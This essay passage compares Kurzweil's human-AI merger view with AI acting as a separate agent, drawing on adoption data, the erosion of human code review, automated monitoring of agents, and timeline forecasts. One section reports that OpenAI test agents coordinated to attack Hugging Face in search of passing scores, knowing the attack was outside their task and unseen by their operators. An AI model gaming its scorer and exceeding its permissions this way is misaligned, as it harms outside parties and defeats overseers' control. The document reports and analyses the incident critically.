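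The reply has some force, since the chatbots in the Oxford study plainly had knowledge that never reached the user's final answer. But it explains the failures better than it supports a better link as the remedy. In that study and in the first trial with doctors, the AI did very well on its own, so the easiest way to recover the lost performance would have been to let the AI answer. A better link makes the person's contribution matter only if the person knows or notices something that the AI doesn't.

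Günes trusted his engines when he shouldn't have, and some of the doctors may have distrusted the AI when they should have trusted it. A faster connection would deliver the AI's advice sooner, but it wouldn't help people judge when to follow it.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Doctors and an AI would each diagnose the same cases alone and record how confident they were. Researchers would use half the cases to fit a simple formula that combined the two answers as accurately as possible, then test it on the other half. Neither the AI's interface nor the doctors' pride would affect how the formula combined the answers, so its accuracy would show how much the doctors' judgement can contribute when it is used well. The same doctors would then work through similar cases with the AI in the ordinary way.

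Suppose the AI alone gets 90 per cent right, the formula gets 94 and the doctors using the AI at their screens get 80. The doctors' knowledge could then add four percentage points to the AI's accuracy, but poor teamwork would be hiding this. If the formula also got 90, the doctors' answers would add nothing to the AI's, and delivering them faster would not help.

If the formula did better than the AI, the researchers could randomly divide the doctors into four groups. One would keep the ordinary screen, one would get a better interface, one would practice spotting the AI's typical mistakes, and one would get both the interface and the practice. Improvement in the interface group would suggest that the link was a problem, and improvement in the practice group would suggest that trust was. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the formula's lead over the AI was shrinking,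 as the centaurs' lead did in chess.

This design measures only what people already know, so it can't rule out that a real merger would give them new abilities. To test that, researchers would need to compare implants with laptops in healthy volunteers and add a third arm in which the AI works alone. Without that arm, they could find that the implant group beat the laptop group by a wide margin and miss that both did worse than the AI.

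## How AI is used in practice: extension of people or separate agent

In 2014 Kurzweil wrote in TIME that AI was in one or two billion hands rather than one or two, and that within a decade it would enhance the mental abilities of virtually everyone. By October 2026 enough people were using capable AI that these claims could be checked against what people do with it and what AI systems do unsupervised.

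### A billion pairs of hands

Kurzweil was right that AI would spread widely, but "virtually everyone" was too optimistic. OpenAI, one of several large providers, counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. Use varies greatly between countries. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's use of its AI model, Claude, with the country's working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its population would suggest and Nigeria's was 0.2 times, a 23-fold difference per working-age person. Nigerians may prefer other chatbots, but the low figure is relevant because Kurzweil used a child in Africa with a smartphone as his example of AI's reach.

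People can also run AI without depending on the company that made it. The makers of open-weight models publish the trained system, so anyone with enough computing power can use and change it. In March 2026 the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3 per cent in a public ranking based on people's votes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If that is a gap in ratings, it comes to about 50 points, and by the Elo formula used in chess, voters would prefer the closed model about 57 times in 100. Open models support Kurzweil's claim that no small group controls AI, but they also mean that no company could recall a copy that somebody had put to harmful use.

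For the merger view, how people use AI matters more than how many do. Anthropic separates conversations in which a person works through a task with Claude from those in which the person hands the whole task over. In September 2025, people handed over the task in about half of conversations on the Claude.ai chatbot. The share was 77 per cent for businesses using the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude. In the January 2026 edition of the research, people worked with Claude in just over half of chatbot conversations, while API users still handed over the task in most cases.

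Someone who asks Claude to translate a letter has handed over a whole task, but they chose the letter and will probably read the translation. When software sends Claude ten thousand customer complaints overnight, perhaps nobody reads the answers. Both count as automation, so the 77 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of this work people check.

Programmers come closest to the constant companionship that Kurzweil predicted. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026, and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The study covered only interactive sessions, so it leaves out agents that work with nobody at the keyboard.

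### Agents that work alone for longer

AI agents can now finish much longer tasks without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours in tests by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. That is close to the longest task length METR's tests can measure. The 16 hours is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time, so the figure doesn't measure how long the model runs or how reliable it is.

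People also interrupt agents less often. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more independence than users were giving them.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude had not reached AL5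 in any area Anthropic measured.

Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, so at least 64 per cent was still collaborative. Defenders of the merger view can fairly point to the collaborative share, which is larger than the share Claude leads. But the share Claude leads grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and Anthropic achieved that growth without integrating people more closely with AI.

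Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledges using its own models to make them. It also had reasons to welcome a high figure. It sells Claude, and Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown only days earlier. Modest errors in the ratings wouldn't erase such a large rise, but the exact percentage deserves little trust until outsiders have repeated the exercise.

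The people who supervise this work can see only a small part of it, and software does nearly all the monitoring of individual actions. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Software screened each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. Mint adds that a second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. The employees who set the tasks also look at the results.

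Human review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

### What happened to human review at one company

The best evidence on that bottleneck comes from a company that uses AI but doesn't build it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before they are merged into the shared version.

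The firm reached its target after ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the firm attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI, but He and colleagues don't credit AI with the whole increase. When they compared each developer with their own earlier output, and with colleagues in the same month, AI use accounted for an increase by a factor of about 1.46. Even that estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

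The firm's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because it had more active developers, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed about 211 of those 310, compared with 89 of the original 100, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

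The human reviews also became less thorough. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently could not do more careful reading as the work piled up.

Reviewers still accepted most of the work, with the share of pull requests merged falling only from 91 to 85 per cent. The share that reversed an earlier change, a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, in which case much of the human checking had been unnecessary and people were contributing less than they thought. Alternatively, the AI-written code may contain faults that take longer to show up, which He and colleagues could not rule out because they had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. If human checking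 was needed to catch such faults, the firm was doing without it in about a third of cases.

This was one enthusiastic firm with no limit on its spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their productivity estimates as an upper bound. Public code shows a similar but less uniform decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with such traces. That gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the code. The decline is clearer among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators". People reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024, and later less than 30 per cent, or 40 per cent when the comparison is limited to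 the same active projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, people closed most pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI without explicit review.

None of this code shows an AI pursuing its own aims. Developers asked for the features and the company wanted them. But people can't judge a change they haven't read, and the defenders of human–AI teams expected judgement to be the human's lasting contribution.

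### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and had launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not asked them to do this and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), did not know it was happening.

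These numbers come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, produced after six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but still joined in.

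The agents also misunderstood the test. Hundreds of them attacked a real company to get past a check on how they had obtained their answers, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never put that check in place.

METR may be wrong about the agents' motive. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning also doesn't always show what causes its behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's earlier account, in which the agents were trying to steal solutions. In both accounts, the agents were looking for something that would help them pass the test.

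According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other such incidents across all the major AI companies, though probably few involved as many agents. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

### Separate action and separate goals

Defenders of the merger view can reply that people were behind all of it. OpenAI chose to run a hacking test, supplied the computers and set the tasks. The agents tried to pass because people had trained them to do well on tests. Developers asked for the code that nobody reviewed, and Anthropic's staff decide what Claude should research. On this view, the agents are tools that sometimes go wrong, and the remedy is better instructions and safeguards.

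This is largely correct about where the agents' aims came from. But Omohundro's chess robot also got its goal from a person, and the danger lay in what it would do to achieve that goal. An agent isn't an extension of a person just because that person gave it a task. If the 700 agents had been extensions of OpenAI's staff, as a hand is an extension of a person, somebody at OpenAI would have known that the agents were attacking another company.

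Kurzweil expected future conflicts to be among groups of people, each enhanced by AI, but OpenAI and Hugging Face had no conflict for the agents to pursue. One safeguard he mentioned in 2014 was to define each program's mission clearly and use encryption to prevent unauthorized uses. This safeguard might stop a thief from using an AI, but here the users were authorized and the agents departed from the mission on their own.

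The attack is much weaker evidence for the other half of the separate-agent view, an AI with a stable goal that people don't share and that persists from one task to the next. These agents were trying to pass a particular test, and most of their activity died down when their runs ended. However, some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own task, to gain information for the group. This might suggest an aim beyond their own score, but some of them already believed they had disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose.

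Researchers could test whether the same models have a stable goal by giving them unrelated tasks, with different scorers or none, and checking whether they still seek the same things when doing so no longer helps. METR has asked for investigations into what drove such incidents and how training produced it.

None of this rules out a later merger. Engineers could one day connect a person's brain to the kind of agent that now works alone. The other 29,999 agents on the same platform would still be separate, and someone would have to decide whether to keep running them.

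## Forecasts of which comes first

AI agents that work on their own already exist, so a merger could protect people from them only if strong augmentation or uploading arrived before the agents became far more capable than any human. Most forecasters give a date for either AI or brain technology, but Kurzweil has given dates for both.

### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029, meaning a machine that matches the best person at every task. He expects a wireless link between brains and the cloud in the late 2030s and the Singularity, when people will have expanded their own intelligence a millionfold, by 2045. On this timeline, AI would overtake unaided people about sixteen years before that very advanced merger.

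Kurzweil's figures give a rough idea of how far ahead AI could get before the link arrives. He says that the computing a dollar buys, after inflation, has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 18 months. If AI matched people in 2029 and its computing power then grew at that rate, it would have 64 times as much by 2038. At the yearly doubling he described in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), it would have 512 times as much. More computing doesn't translate directly into more intelligence, but Kurzweil expects better software to add to the gain.

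In an October 2024 interview, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of Kurzweil's talks, Diamandis asked him why the Singularity is so far off if AI reaches human level by 2029 and keeps doubling. Kurzweil replied that the 2030s would bring things beyond human ability, but that this would be like having more humans, which "amplifies us" without being the Singularity. He rejected a hard takeoff and expected fast exponential growth without a sudden jump. When Diamandis mentioned digital superintelligence, Kurzweil said it would be within us.

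A gradual takeoff would give people more time to react, but on his dates AI would still be ahead for most of a decade. His remark that superintelligence will be within us applies to the period after the link exists. For the years before that, he relies mostly on general optimism. When asked in March 2025 why a hostile superintelligence wouldn't appear, he said he was not totally optimistic, then cited rising life expectancy and chatbots that make fewer things up.

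He gave Science Friday a more specific reason, which is that companies work hard to avoid harm because they fear liability. OpenAI had that motive in July 2026 but didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Honigmann, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book for The Spectator, reports that it lists rogue AI among the threats to humanity and therefore to the Singularity. Kurzweil is "cautiously optimistic" about avoiding these threats, but he accepts that a separate AI could arrive first and prevent the merger.

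### How his earlier predictions turned out

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent. Luu notes in *futurist predictions* that other people often repeat this figure, and Diamandis quoted it to Kurzweil in the 2024 interview.

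Independent scorers were much harsher. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them. They judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent.

Only a little of the difference comes from predictions that Kurzweil counted as essentially correct because he expected them to come true within a few years. Without those, he would still have scored 78 per cent. Most of the disagreement is over what the predictions meant. He had written that personal computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people carried music players in their shirt pockets or wore them as pins. In 2005 he told an audience that by 2010 computers would disappear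 and images would be "written directly to our retina", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. A few specialized displays did project images into the eye, but his listeners probably expected something more common.

The percentages also depend on how a scorer divides the text into predictions. One passage predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for a passage whose only bold claim was wrong. Many of the predictions are also correlated, because they all depend on computers getting cheaper.

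His predictions for 2019 did worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, volunteers in a follow-up judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide about the rest. These percentages don't reflect how bold the forecasts were or that they were made twenty years ahead. Luu, who rates several forecasters, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, but attributes this mostly to Caplan making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of people's bad bets.

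For the merger view, Kurzweil's record on computing matters separately from his record on bodies and brains. A commenter on Armstrong's results thought he did much better on software than on hardware and biology. He predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. His 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looked absurd to most experts at the time, and several forecasters now give similar dates. But he also expected engineers to build ordinary computer chips from carbon nanotubes by 2019, which they still don't do, and nobody has virtual reality that convincingly reproduces the whole sense of touch. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, when he would be in his mid-seventies, but it apparently could not.

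In his 1999 book, he also predicted that in 2029 there would be high-bandwidth connections to the brain, and that implants to improve memory and reasoning would be becoming available. That date is about three years away, and surgeons have so far given brain–computer implants to roughly a hundred trial participants, mostly to restore movement or speech.

The difference probably comes from his method. Kurzweil extends the curve of computing prices, which has decades of data behind it. He says such curves apply only to information technologies, and not, for example, to razors. A brain link is partly an information technology, because it contains chips. But cheaper chips don't speed up the immune system's reaction to an implant or shorten a five-year safety trial. He has no curve for nanorobots in the brain, because nobody has built one.

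The nearest thing to them may be at Subsense, a Californian start-up that Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026. The company plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap, so that they can stimulate neurons or read neural activity (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, but the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. To meet Kurzweil's date, the company or a rival would have to get from mice to healthy customers in about twelve years. BrainGate's device is still experimental, although it was first implanted in patients in 2004.

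If Kurzweil's forecasts were all ten years too early, AI would arrive in 2039 and the brain link in the late 2040s, still in that order. The order would change only if he were more wrong about AI than about brains, and his record suggests he is more wrong about brains.

### What other forecasters expect

Recent forecasts for AI differ by about twenty years. Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events. Rodriguez interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about his forecasts; Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The last two forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any mental work people can.

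| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez | AGI | 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

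Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. For the earlier Metaculus date, one system has to pass several tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. For the later one, it must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. A system could be extremely dangerous without that ability. The institute's definition is stricter still, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

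The institute's 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. Halving that, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. They may be too cautious, and the institute says in another 2026 publication that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Metaculus forecasters choose what to forecast, and people who expect AI soon may be more eager to answer questions about it. Kokotajlo is one person, though his group publishes its reasoning. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, AI would go from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 160 hours, in just over a year. But these figures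 are for well-defined tasks and a 50% success rate, and the trend may not last.

The merger view is strongest if Kurzweil's forecast for brain links is right but his AI forecast is too early. If the links arrived in the late 2030s, as he predicts, and AGI arrived in 2050, as the institute forecasts, people would have about a decade of enhanced thinking before AI surpassed them in every profession. This is possible, but it requires accepting his less reliable forecasts and rejecting his more reliable one. AI could also do much of its damage before it met that strict definition of AGI.

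Uploading looks later still. The Allen Institute expects emulating a human brain to take a few decades. In 2011 the order seemed more open. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) collected 35 replies from people at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2150. Of the 32 who answered a question about what the first one would be like, 8 expected something very close to an upload, 12 a design substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 a completely artificial one.

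Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone that would show human-level AI was less than five years away. Several named an emulated animal, such as a mouse, a dog or a monkey. Nobody has emulated any of these, but AI has come much closer to human level in other ways. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the poll "with a large grain of salt", because the respondents were few and had chosen to attend a conference on the subject. The poll also offered no option for a living person with an implant, so it did not measure what respondents thought of Kurzweil's main route.

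An earlier project did cover augmentation. In about 2008 the Singularity Institute built The Uncertain Future, an online tool in which users estimated how much drugs, implants and better interfaces would multiply the world's scientific progress. Users could choose from several positions. One was that evolution had already optimized the brain and that limits on human experiments would keep gains small. Another was that the gain would be tenfold or more, and its supporting text cited a poll in which 20 per cent of scientists said they took drugs to improve their performance. The poll is good evidence that scientists want to think better, but it isn't good evidence that the drugs work.

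According to a third position, better search software and better organization of research would multiply productivity by two to ten without changing anyone's brain. Researchers can adopt such software within weeks. If the software produced most of the gain, people would become more productive without moving closer to merging with AI.

### Changing the order

All these forecasts assume that people keep developing AI. Governments could instead hold AI back while trying to make people more intelligent, as some of the strongest critics of merger want.

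Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train modern AI without designing its inner workings, and so cannot choose what goals it ends up with. A superintelligence with the wrong goals, they say, would kill everyone as a side effect of using the world for something else, leaving no chance to try again. They want an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence and put powerful computer chips under supervision. The threshold for supervision might be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. During the halt, they would support augmenting human intelligence, hoping that more capable researchers could learn to control an AI's goals, a problem they think is too hard for today's researchers.

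Yudkowsky still expects augmented people to lose an open race against AI. During a halt in AI development, however, they would only need to be good enough at science to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, or to recognize that they couldn't, rather than able to match one themselves.

Kurzweil would join brains to AI as AI improves, whereas most proposals for augmentation during a halt to AI development would change human biology and leave AI out of the brain. The resulting people would be smarter but would still have ordinary human brains, which avoids much of the worry about a machine part with aims of its own.

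The genetic route that is closest to use is embryo selection. Doctors fertilize several eggs in a laboratory, read the embryos' DNA, and implant the one with the best predicted score. The expected gain is roughly:

gain = m × r × 7.5 IQ points

Here 7.5 points is an estimate of how much embryos from the same parents typically differ because of common genetic variants, m is how many standard deviations the best embryo in the batch is above the average, and r is the accuracy of the prediction, from 0 to 1. For ten embryos, m is about 1.54, so a perfect predictor would add about 11.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) published that estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated a gain of only about 2.5 points with the predictors available at the time.

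A small average gain can produce many more exceptional people. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If a group's average rose and its spread stayed the same, this would become about one in 430 with a rise of 2.5 points, or one in 78 with a rise of 11.5 points. Such gains would not take anyone beyond the existing human range, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about modest augmentation in 2008.

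Repeating the selection could raise intelligence further. Researchers would grow eggs and sperm from the best embryo's stem cells, combine them to make new embryos, and select again, completing several generations in a laboratory before any child was born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add up to 65 IQ points. Scientists have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs, but the method would have to work reliably and safely with human cells. The genetic predictions might also fail for combinations of genes that no living person has.

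Both methods produce babies, and a child conceived in 2027 would finish a doctorate in the early 2050s, so the halt would have to last at least 25 years, and longer if the laboratory work took another decade. Editing the genes of adults could be much faster because the patients might already be scientists. But thousands of variants affect intelligence, each only slightly, so doctors might have to make hundreds of changes in billions of brain cells. Merge Labs faces a similar difficulty in delivering its proteins throughout the brain. Many of the variants probably act while the brain is growing, in which case changing them in an adult would achieve little.

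A halt to AI development could also help implants and uploads, since they are late mainly in comparison with AI. But it might slow them down too, because software has done most of the recent work of tracing neurons, and Kurzweil counts on AI to speed up medicine generally. A treaty could allow narrow programs for biology and ban more general systems, but somebody would have to decide which programs qualified and keep checking them as they improved.

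The most obvious objection is that governments wouldn't keep such a treaty for a generation. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that competition between the United States and China is likely to override normal caution. One ending of *AI 2027* has developers pause just in time to make AI safe, which he called a "terrifying path". A long halt would also become harder to enforce as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed to build a given AI. Inspectors might have to lower the limit repeatedly, until it covered equipment owned by many ordinary businesses.

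Supporters can answer that even a temporary halt would be useful, and that without one the augmented people would arrive too late. That is a good reason to attempt a halt if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. It is a weaker reason to rely on augmentation, because the selected children would still be in primary school if the treaty collapsed after ten years.

The augmented people might also make things worse. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims in people any more than in machines, and Yudkowsky worried in 2008 that an enhanced person could build a dangerous AI alone. Some of the children might find AI research exciting and oppose the halt. They would have every right to, even if their parents or governments had bred them to solve this one problem. Rich families would also probably get access to selection first, unless governments paid for it.

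Finally, a halt would delay any good that AI could do. Kurzweil expects AI to cure most diseases and to stop ageing by the mid-2030s. If he is right, millions of people would die for each year of delay. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 104 at the end of a 25-year halt that began in 2027.
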